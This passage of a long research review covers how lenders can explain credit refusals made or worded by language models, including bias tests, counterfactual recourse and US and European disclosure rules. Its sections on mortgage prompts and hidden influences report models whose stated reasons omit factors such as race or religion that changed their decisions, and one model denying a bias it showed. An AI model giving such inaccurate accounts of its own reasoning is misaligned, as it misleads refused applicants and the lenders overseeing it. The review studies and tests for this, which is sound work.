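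The contrast is clearer for the interest rate, where higher rates lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised LightGBM's. A language model that had to guess LightGBM's reasons could therefore easily get the direction of an effect wrong, as phi-2 did with income.

### Race in mortgage prompts

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested whether an applicant's race influenced a model's lending recommendations. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and turned each into six prompts that differed only in the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (one of three). GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher.

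The experiment contained 3,000 pairs of prompts that differed only in race, so the gap amounts to a net 255 approvals that became refusals when "white" changed to "Black". The disparities were larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, the researchers estimate that the higher rate would add about $35,700 to a Black borrower's interest over 30 years on an average loan.

The researchers instructed the model to reply with only its two answers, so the study can't show what reasons it would have given. They did separately ask GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics, but it did not behave that way in the experiment.

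Reasons for individual refusals might not have revealed the effect either. In Matton's nursing example, the candidates' gender changed the answer, but none of the explanations mentioned it. A mortgage file nearly always contains an acceptable reason to cite, such as a credit score of 640 or heavy debts, and these facts also influenced GPT-4 Turbo. A refusal letter could therefore list only factors that influenced the decision and still omit the one that made the difference.

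A newer reasoning model might acknowledge an explicit race label, since such models often mention conspicuous hints, but it seems less likely to acknowledge subtler signals. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when they replaced the label with names or cities that suggested an applicant's race, and they saw similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) ran similar race swaps on five open-weight models and traced information about race through the models' layers. They concluded that the bias was deeply embedded and that instructions might only mask it. They instead added a correction to the model's activations, which reduced the gap by a third on average and by up to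 70%.

If an instruction eliminates the gap in the actual decisions, applicants benefit whatever happens inside the model. But the gap could return when the lender rewords the prompt or uses the model for another task, so the lender would have to repeat the test after every change. The same test can help explain a single refusal. If the lender changes only the name on a refused application and the model then approves it, the name affected the outcome, whatever reasons the model gave.

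### Training one model to decide and explain

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) try to make the explanation part of the decision. In their system, LEXMA, a language model writes private reasoning, then an explanation, and then "Approved" or "Denied". They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on US mortgage applications from 2024. The training data included 41 facts about each application but excluded race, ethnicity and sex.

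Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. If GPT-5 disagreed with the real lender's decision, the researchers told it to reconsider and try again.
2. On another 15,000 applications, the model wrote several complete answers to each file and got a reward for every one whose decision matched the lender's.
3. On 1,000 applications, it got rewards for explanations to applicants that were polite and easy to read.

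When writing for loan officers, the finished model matched the real lenders' decisions in 84.5% of test cases, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.9% for GPT-5. XGBoost reached 87.5%. The lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications, so approving every application would have scored about 75%.

#### Quality without a test of faithfulness

Cheng and colleagues measured how readers judged the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanation to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. Members of the public preferred it in 78% of 536 comparisons and rated it clearer, fairer and more trustworthy. Readers saw the decision with the explanation, and the original model's decisions were much less accurate, so some of the preference may have been for better decisions.

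The argument for faithfulness is that the explanation comes before the decision, so rewarding a correct decision also reinforces the explanation that led to it. But experiments with chain of thought have found that a model can write an explanation first and still decide on other grounds. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't discourage this. The first stage also teaches the model to give reasons that GPT-5 found suitable, which may differ from the reasons behind the model's own decisions.

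In one of the paper's examples, a borrower in Ohio with an income of $42,000 wanted to refinance a house with a $205,000 loan. The original model approved the loan, while the trained model refused it, giving low income as the reason. The real lender had also refused, and Cheng and colleagues treat the match as a sign of better reasoning. They could have tested whether income drove the trained model's refusal by raising the income in the file and running the model again.

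The published error rates also imply that the finished system approves about 74% of applications when it writes for loan officers and about 88% when it writes for applicants, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. At least 14 in every 100 applicants would therefore get a friendly approval message while the officer's note on the same file recommended refusal.

Before the training in politeness and readability, the approval rate with the applicant prompt was about 75%. Cheng and colleagues say that this training left the decisions largely unchanged because accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the model made fewer wrong refusals and more wrong approvals. The friendlier wording may have led the model to approve, or the training may have changed the decision directly. Either way, a lender using such a system should take the decision from only one version and have the other version explain it.

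### How far the results apply to lending today

Most of the data is old or incomplete. German Credit dates from the 1970s, and the LendingClub loans date from 2007 to 2016. The mortgage applications are recent, but the public records omit credit scores, so Bowen and colleagues invented them and LEXMA did not use any. The lender may have refused an applicant because of a payment history that was not in the model's input.

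Many of the "refusals" are also simulated. The LendingClub datasets contain only people who received a loan, so both studies that use them explain predictions of default for accepted borrowers. People whom lenders refuse may have different credit files and be refused for different reasons. Some inputs, such as the grade and the interest rate, record LendingClub's own judgement of the borrower, so they would make poor reasons in a refusal letter.

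All of these experiments used files with at most a few dozen facts, mostly table columns written out as text. A conventional scoring model handles such files well. None of the experiments included the kind of material that is the main reason to use a language model, such as the example applicant's statement about reduced working hours or forty pages of business accounts.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026 either. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated their explanations in October 2026 but used older and cheaper models. The better models in that study made far fewer sign errors, so newer ones may be better still at explaining a supplied list. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in models that make the decisions, because Bowen and colleagues found racial disparities in several generations of models.

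The studies in which a language model makes the decision also don't check whether changing the facts it cited for refusing a particular applicant would change its answer. This is the most important test for a refusal letter. The studies instead measure which factors affect decisions, what models say about factors in general, or how much readers like the explanations.

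## Counterfactual explanations and whether acting on them works

An applicant who fixes everything a refusal letter mentions may still be refused again. A counterfactual explanation is meant to prevent this by stating how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

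Recourse is narrower than a counterfactual because it covers only changes the applicant can make that would reverse the decision. "You would have been approved if you were ten years older" may be a true counterfactual, but it offers no recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, count only changes to inputs a person can act on, such as income. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, note that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They recommend searching for actions instead, and accounting for whatever else each action changes. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calls the distinction between counterfactuals and recourse a key development in the field.

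### Searching a scoring model

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed file x′ that minimizes:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

- x is the applicant's file, f is the model's score and y′ is the score the applicant needs.
- λ sets how much reaching that score matters. The program raises it until the result is close enough.
- d is the distance between the two files, added up over all the factors.
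- MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of factor k, a measure of how much borrowers typically differ on it. Dividing by it puts months and percentages on a common scale.

For the toy scoring model, suppose the deviations are 40 months of history, 20 percentage points of credit use, one late payment and one inquiry. Each of these changes would bring the example applicant's risk just under the 10% cut-off:

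| Changed file | Distance |
|---|---|
| No late payment, 80 months of history | 2.65 |
| 133 months of history | 2.98 |
| No late payment, 38% of credit in use | 3.45 |

The nearest file belongs to someone whose history is five and a half years longer than the applicant's. If borrowers' histories varied half as much, the third file would be nearest, even though the applicant and the scoring model would be the same.

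Ustun and colleagues developed a search that excludes impossible changes. For linear models, it either finds the easiest allowed change that would reverse the decision or proves that there is none. In one test on credit card data, some people had no way to change the decision because the model used a column recording whether they had *ever* defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a column for recent defaults. Their search also exposes odd behaviour in a model. For one 28-year-old, a suggested set of changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

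Counterfactuals can also reveal discrimination, but they can't rule it out. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades, and the counterfactuals for black students changed their race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

### Searching a prompt

For text, programs typically swap key words and rerun the model after each swap. This method works on a loan file, but there are no columns to limit the search and no obvious way to measure how far an edited file is from the original. A deciding model might approve the example applicant if "my hours were cut" became "I worked a reduced schedule", even though the applicant's circumstances are the same. That result is evidence of a fault in the model and gives the applicant no useful advice. A lender can avoid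 such results by changing only facts and keeping the wording fixed. If the model samples its output at random, the lender also has to compare probabilities or repeat each run, since a single approval may be due to chance.

It would be easier to ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had at most 1,936 possible cases, so the researchers could run each model on every case and find the true nearest counterfactual. They then tested the change each model suggested in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answer.

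When asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested too little. On the income data, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In lending, the first kind of answer would tell applicants they would be approved if they had no debts and twenty years of credit history. The second would lead them to make a change too small to get the loan approved.

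Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures, since 91% of one model's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. The models are now old, and later work has found that larger models do better. A lender can still check any suggestion by running the changed file through the model.

### What the advice takes for granted

Advice based on a counterfactual may fail in practice even if the suggested change would reverse the model's decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several assumptions behind such advice, three of which matter most here.

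Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in the applicant's data corresponds to something the applicant can do. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing jobs, which take different amounts of time and effort. The lender doesn't know which of these a particular applicant can do. It could find out by collecting more data about people's health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues consider that a privacy disaster.

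Another assumption is that everything else stays the same. Someone who finds a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, so a lender whose model uses both may refuse them again. If the letter mentioned only income, they had no warning. Side effects can also help. Suppose the example applicant waits 16 months, pays on time and applies for no other credit. The history grows to 30 months, the late payment drops out of the past-year column, and the inquiries drop out of the six-month column. The toy model's risk estimate falls to 9.9%, and the lender approves the loan even though the applicant still uses 87% of their credit. None of the three counterfactuals in the table includes this route to approval.

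Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats factors as independent, and defend this assumption when the goal is to find errors in the data. If a credit bureau has recorded a late payment that never happened, correcting it doesn't change the applicant's other data. Counterfactuals are therefore more reliable for deciding which records to check than for advising applicants what to do.

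The third assumption is that the model stays fixed while the applicant makes the change, but lenders retrain their models regularly. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites findings that recourse can fail when the data shift and that a counterfactual for one model may not work on another that is equally good. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that researchers usually assume nothing changes except through the applicant's own actions. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep the old model for that applicant or agree by contract to honour the counterfactual within a set period. Either would protect the applicant but could oblige the lender to make a loan it now expects to lose money on.

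Barocas and colleagues also warn that choosing which counterfactual to present gives the lender power. For example, the lender could tell an applicant what to change to qualify for a high-interest loan and not mention that different changes would qualify them for a cheaper one.

### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) tests a simpler failure, in which the explanation is true but incomplete. It describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Two rules bar the family, because its net assets exceed $100,000 and it owns a home suitable to live in. Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

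Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while all other facts and what the person is asking for stay the same. For example, if a student wants a particular grant, applying for a different one doesn't count as recourse.

Here a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal regardless of the rest of the file. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites none of the facts in a reason, an applicant who acts on it leaves those facts unchanged and is refused again. The family's two reasons share no fact, so citing only one is not enough. If all the reasons had a changeable fact in common, citing any one of them in full would be enough.

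The discussion of faithfulness measures compared two refusal letters. Letter B is recourse-valid because it named one fact from each of the two patterns that could lead to a refusal. Letter A is not recourse-valid because it named both facts from a single pattern.

#### Rules and models

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that can check every possible case. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, addressing just one reason would not reverse at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, a set of access rules for GitHub, the reasons share a fact about the person's role, and addressing any one of them was enough to reverse the refusal. These shares count every combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants face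 several reasons.

Twenty language models then explained a sample of 420 refusals, although the larger ones covered only the 210 with several reasons. The models received the rules, the case and the decision, and the standard prompt was to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Including variations on the prompt, the models produced 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels matched the automated verdicts 95% of the time.

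#### Checking for correctness misses the problem

The study measures how well checking whether an explanation names a true reason separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this check scored 0.93 for the smaller models when a refusal had only one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when it had several. Of the explanations that named at least one complete reason, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them.

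Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the stated reasons were true. Three judges gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their ratings scored 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but the weakest judge scored 0.67. A lender that uses a model to check its letters therefore has to ask whether acting on them would work, and test whether the model can answer that accurately.

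#### Stronger models and better prompts

The five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. The 11 smallest models, with 8 to 21 billion weights, ranged from 23% to 70%. All groups did worse as the reasons multiplied:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small models, standard prompt | Small models, asked for every rule | Commercial models, standard prompt |
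|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had room to improve. Gemma-3-12B rose from 23% to 84%. The commercial models gained at most 5 points because their scores were already near the maximum. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal.

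Asking the three small models tested to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Giving the models the complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, raised their average to 95%. Without the rules, the strongest open model fell from 97% to 58%.

These figures are generous because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would work, even one not mentioned in the explanation. Arunkumar V also extracted and applied the specific changes proposed in the explanations. When 13 models wrote to the person directly, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

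### From benefit rules to loans

None of the seven rule sets concerns lending. But lenders also use fixed cut-offs, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or with debts above a set share of income. An applicant who fails two such rules is in the same position as the family with the house, so the same argument about overlapping reasons applies. The percentages don't apply to lending, since they depend on the particular rules and cases.

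A score works differently because its factors can offset each other. In the toy model, none of the three changes (removing the late payment, clearing the cards or removing all the inquiries) would be enough alone, but some combinations would. When a language model makes the decision, nobody has a list of rules from which to compute the reasons.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on records from FICO, the credit-scoring company, and examined the people it would refuse. Of these people, 41% could get approved by changing one factor, 37% would have to change several at once, and 22% could do nothing to get approved. The researchers then listed the four factors with the highest SHAP values for each person, as a lender might in a notice. In 77% of the lists, no factor would reverse the decision if the person changed it alone.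 Much of that was unavoidable, since 59% of the people had no such factor. Among those who did, the SHAP lists included one for only about 55%, and lists made with LIME included one for about 18%.

An applicant may also need to change a useful factor by a specific amount. In another dataset, a tree-based model would approve one applicant if they cut their credit utilization from 99% to 66%, but not if they cut it to 55%. The applicant could not learn this from a notice citing "credit utilization".

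### Accurate notices and second refusals

US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require that acting on those reasons would lead to approval. The official comments also discourage listing more than four. In Arunkumar V's sample, refusals with four or more reasons required changes to 4.5 facts on average to reverse, so an applicant who acted on four accurate reasons could still be refused again.

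The housing explanation would probably be unlawful as a credit notice if the lender had applied both rules, because a notice can't leave out a principal reason. But some software may stop at the first rule an applicant fails. In that case the second rule would play no part in the decision, and a notice naming only the first would be accurate. The applicant would discover the second rule by applying again.

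Cheon and colleagues propose listing only factors that could each reverse the decision on their own, and giving no list to applicants who have no such factor. This would avoid false hope, but a US lender couldn't use such a list as the notice itself, which must also name principal reasons the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues attribute this conflict to different aims. A list of principal reasons justifies the decision, while a counterfactual helps the applicant get a different one, and the easiest factor to change may not be the one that counted most.

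A lender can serve both aims by keeping the list of reasons and adding tested advice separately. At a minimum, it could follow Arunkumar V's suggestion and tell applicants when more than one reason applies. Cheon and colleagues similarly suggest warning people who would have to change several factors together. The warning to the example applicant could be a single sentence: "Correcting only one of these may not be enough for approval."

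## Whether current methods can satisfy the duty to explain

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, call the way financial firms now explain language models "regulatory compliance theater". XAI stands for explainable AI. Applied to lending, their argument runs as follows:

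1. The law requires a lender to give accurate reasons for refusing credit.
2. Attributions can't supply those reasons for a language model. Exact Shapley values take too much computation, and LIME can rank the factors differently each time it runs on the same input.
3. The model's own stated reasons can't supply them either, because they are often unfaithful.
4. The lender has no other source of accurate reasons.
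5. Therefore, a lender that uses a language model can't comply.

Guo and colleagues see either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do as solutions. The second option suggests that some uses of a language model may already be acceptable, so it matters which premises hold for each use.

### How much the law asks for

Guo and colleagues cover six regulatory frameworks, but these don't all impose the same duty. One comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which doesn't regulate lenders. The guidance from Singapore and Hong Kong is mainly about how banks control their systems. A refused applicant's right to reasons comes from consumer credit and data protection law.

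According to *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the factors that weighed most in a decision ("rationale explainability") but not to explain the mechanisms behind the model's output ("model explainability"). The official comments support this reading, since they don't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted. European law requires a fuller explanation, in plain language rather than as a formula.

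The first premise is therefore true if "reasons" means the factors behind a decision, and false if it means the language model's internal workings. A lender is in breach if it names the wrong factors or leaves out a principal one, but not merely because researchers can't trace the model's full computation.

### Whether the cost of exact values matters

Guo and colleagues are right that exact Shapley values take too long to compute for a long prompt. But *TRACE* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems, notes that the TreeSHAP method computes exact values for tree-based models in a manageable time. This objection therefore doesn't apply when a tree-based model makes the decision and a language model only explains it.

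When a language model makes the lending decision, the lender can score whole facts and accept approximate scores. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs per loan, while an exact calculation for their 21 facts would take about 2.1 million. Their program adds the facts one at a time in a random order, records how the output changes, repeats this in reverse order, and averages the results over about ten random orders. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per run, this would cost 44 cents per loan instead of about $2,100. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) also provides an efficient version of this method for language models that classify financial tables.

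An approximation contains random error, but a US notice doesn't have to rank its reasons, so the error matters only if it changes which factors are listed. If the fourth and fifth factors are far apart, a larger sample will separate them. If they are nearly equal, the lender can name both, since the four-reason maximum is only a recommendation.

LIME's instability is a more serious problem. *TRACE* argues that an explanation that depends on the random seed does not answer a compliance officer who asks why a loan was denied. Fixing the seed would make the explanation repeatable, but a different seed could still give a different reason. This is a good argument against using LIME for refusal letters, but not against every attribution method.

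### Choosing the convenient explanation

A more serious problem is that even exact attributions depend on choices the lender makes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. The applicant may want to contest the refusal, while the lender would prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for doing so.

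Researchers explained a tree-based model's prediction for one person in four ways. In a version of SHAP, the first of 12 inputs contributed strongly, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a person on whom the two models agreed.

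Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, and that post-hoc explanations are therefore unsuitable for the law's purposes. That conclusion is too strong for credit notices, because the US rules accept more than one method of choosing reasons and so don't assume a unique answer. Some explanations also make claims that are objectively true or false, such as the counterfactual "the model would have approved you without the late payment and with 38% of your credit in use". All 100 counterfactuals for one applicant can be true.

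The lender controls which reasons the applicant hears, so it can choose a dull one over one that invites a complaint. A supervisor could require lenders to set their method, reference group and selection rule in advance and use them for everyone. That would prevent a lender from picking a convenient reason for each applicant, but it could still choose a convenient rule at the start. A lender could also deceive deliberately. *TRACE* cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that made biased predictions while SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the decisions directly, which would catch some of this.

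### Stated reasons on loan files

Guo and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment with planted biases and the later finding on reward hacking as evidence for the third premise, but neither involves a loan.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications without planting any hints. A language model read a small sample and proposed features that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style. It then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reduced it. The researchers looked at the applications that a model approved in only one version. They counted a feature as a hidden influence if the model approved one version significantly more often than the other and its reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of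 these applications.

Every model had at least one hidden influence, and these influences changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women, three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other, without citing religion in either.

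The premise therefore applies to loan files, but in a weaker form. A shift of 3.7 points is a net change of about 90 decisions in 2,500, so the stated reasons may well be adequate for most refused applicants, but the lender can't tell from the reasoning which applicants are the exceptions.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may disclose more. However, a model with reasoning training had as many hidden influences on loans as a related model without it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more than the others, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant. The study counted these dismissals as disclosure, so a high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that a model correctly describes how applicants' backgrounds influenced its decisions.

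A lender could run this test on the model it uses to make decisions. When the researchers checked the method on a model they had given 40 secret biases, the method found 34. It can find only influences that a person or a model proposes, but it shows that the fourth premise is false as a general claim, because changing the file and running the model again gives evidence about reasons that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

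### The comparison with a loan officer

Debevoise accepts that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate, but argues that people's accounts aren't much better. A loan officer may not know whether her view of the economy affected a refusal, or why she doubted that an applicant's income from a side job would last. Debevoise concludes that explanations as good as a person's are achievable now for most decisions that involve generative AI.

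Debevoise asks readers to suppose that a machine could identify the two factors that weighed most in its decision. It concedes that the model's own answer is unreliable but doesn't explain where else this information, which matters most for a notice, would come from.

The objection about people is still a good one, because replacing a model with an officer doesn't guarantee truthful reasons, and a lender that trusts its officers' accounts has little evidence for them. But US law doesn't lower its standard to match what people manage. An officer's false reason breaches the same rule as a model's, though it is harder to prove. Scale also matters, as Bordt and colleagues note, because a hidden bias in one system can affect tens of thousands of decisions. A lender can test a model by rerunning it on an altered file, which it can't do with an officer. The comparison with officers therefore helps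 a lender's case only if the lender runs those tests.

### Fixing a system without understanding it

Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, thinks supervisors should stop asking banks to interpret language models. With a conventional model, people can look inside and find the part that failed. Hsu argues in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that for a language model it is enough to see where a process went wrong and correct it. He calls this "actionability".

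Hsu's most useful proposal is to split a task into a fixed series of small prompts whose outputs people can check. For a money-laundering investigation, he suggests ten, including prompts to summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign as true or false, and recommend what to do. In lending, "How many payments were late in the past year?" would be a better prompt than "Should the lender approve this application?", because anyone with the file can check the answer. One of his prompts asks for a risk score and its five main drivers "with weight percentages", but the model would generate those percentages as text rather than measure what drove the score.

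Hsu acknowledges that written reasoning can be unfaithful and that long chains of prompts can be brittle. His proposal is meant to manage a bank's risks, not to inform applicants. If a model counts some late payments twice, the bank can rewrite the prompt without knowing why. That helps future applicants, but the bank still owes the people it has already refused an accurate account of why it refused them.

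### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining opaque models after the fact. A lender could replace the original model with any explanation that matched it perfectly. An explanation that matches only 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which cases.

This argument is strongest against proxy models that imitate the original and weaker against a claim about one decision. For example, "The late payment raised your predicted risk" can be completely true without reproducing the rest of the model.

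Rudin also argues that lenders may not need opaque models at all. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires them, at least for structured data with meaningful columns. In her criminal justice example, three short rules based on age and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well, and suggests that the ban could cover credit scoring. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

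The credit experiments partly support her. Language models predicted loan outcomes less well than tree-based models trained on similar data, so accuracy is not a reason to let language models like these decide loans from a short, structured file. But tree-based models aren't readable either, so the experiments don't show that a simple scorecard would match them.

Free text is the obvious exception, though Rudin has worked with it too, predicting electrical failures in New York City from data that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, while understanding and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs. A lender could likewise turn payslips and bank statements into meaningful inputs for a small model.

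### Four designs for the example applicant

Whether the lender can explain the refusal of the $6,000 loan depends on what it uses the language model for:

| Design | US principal reasons | European explanation | Evidence the lender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable scorecard | Yes | Yes | The weights, the applicant's row and a fixed reference group |
| Scoring model with an explaining model | Yes, if the list and the letter are both accurate | Yes, on the same condition | Tests of the list against the scoring model, and of each letter against the list |
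| Language model that extracts fields for a scorecard | Yes, if the fields are plain facts | Yes, if it also covers the extraction | The scorecard evidence, and the source passage for each extracted value |
| Deciding model | Sometimes, for short files | Doubtful | Reruns of this file with changed facts, and tests on many other files |

#### A readable scorecard

With the toy scoring model, the lender can name all four factors and avoid the dispute over which matter most. Anyone with the weights can confirm by arithmetic that each factor raised the applicant's risk relative to a typical successful borrower. For a European explanation, the lender also describes the scoring method in words and identifies a change that would have led to approval.

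The scorecard has no column for the applicant's statement about reduced hours, so only a person could take it into account. An accurate explanation doesn't show that the rule is fair. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that technical details alone don't give applicants knowledge they can act on.

#### A scoring model with an explaining model

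The second and third premises raise few problems here, because TreeSHAP can do the computation if the scoring model is tree-based, and the language model isn't reporting on its own decision. Geng and colleagues stress that a formal attribution method should remain the main source of accountability and that the language model should only pass on its results.

Errors can still enter at both stages. Suppose the list is right for 97% of refused applicants and the letter states it correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 40 of every 1,000 refused applicants get a wrong letter. The lender can reduce errors at the second stage by having ordinary software insert the reasons as fixed sentences, so that the language model writes only the text around them. It should also withhold the rest of the file from the language model. If the language model receives the statement about reduced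 hours, it may give unstable work as a reason, although the scoring model never received that information.

The lender still has to justify the list itself, including its reference group and its treatment of interactions.

#### A language model that only extracts fields

In this design, the language model reads the documents and fills in the four columns. The scorecard then determines the risk estimate, the decision and the reasons, so the main danger is a wrong value in one of the columns. The applicant's file mentions the late payment twice. If the model counts both mentions, the estimated risk rises from 40% to 59%. This applicant would be refused either way, but for someone whose estimate should be 7%, the same mistake would raise it to 14% and turn an approval into a refusal.

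A US notice could then cite "delinquent obligations", which would accurately describe what the lender scored. An applicant who had missed one payment would have no reason to question it. Lenders should print the extracted value, "two late payments", even though the US rules don't require it, because it would reveal the mistake.

Small error rates also add up, a problem Rudin raises about typing errors in COMPAS. If 1% of extracted values are wrong and the errors are independent, about 4% of files with four fields contain an error, compared with about 33% of files with 40 fields.

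The design works only if the fields record facts that someone can check. If a field is "job stability, from 1 to 5", the language model is making part of the credit decision, and the lender needs to find out what affects that rating.

#### A deciding model

Suppose the deciding model refuses the applicant and gives the late payment as its reason. To test this, the lender replaces each of the six facts in the prompt with a more favourable one and reads off the new probability of "deny". With invented results:

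| Change to the file | Probability of "deny" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Steady full-time work instead of reduced hours | 0.55 |
| 30% of credit in use instead of 87% | 0.62 |
| 120 months of history instead of 14 | 0.70 |
| No late payment, in the record or the statement | 0.74 |
| One inquiry instead of five | 0.81 |
| A loan of $3,000 instead of $6,000 | 0.82 |
| All six changes | 0.03 |

The stated reason had some effect, but three other facts had more. A notice based on these results would name reduced hours, credit use, short history and the late payment. Running all 64 combinations would also show how the facts interact, and would take little compute. So for a file this short, the lender can get much better evidence than the model's own explanation, contrary to the fourth premise.

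The last row provides a partial check for missing reasons. Because the model approves the application once all six facts are favourable, nothing else in the prompt was enough on its own to cause the refusal. But something else could have mattered in combination with those facts. For example, the model might treat reduced hours as a serious risk only when the applicant writes informally, and every version the lender tested would contain the informal writing. The lender can also vary the tone, but it can't test every feature of a text.

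The European duty is harder to meet because the lender also has to describe the principles the model applied, which can't be learned from one file. If the file contains forty pages of business accounts, it is doubtful that the lender can meet even the US duty. The accounts contain many overlapping facts, changing one figure can make it contradict another, and the lender has no practical way to show that its list includes every principal reason.
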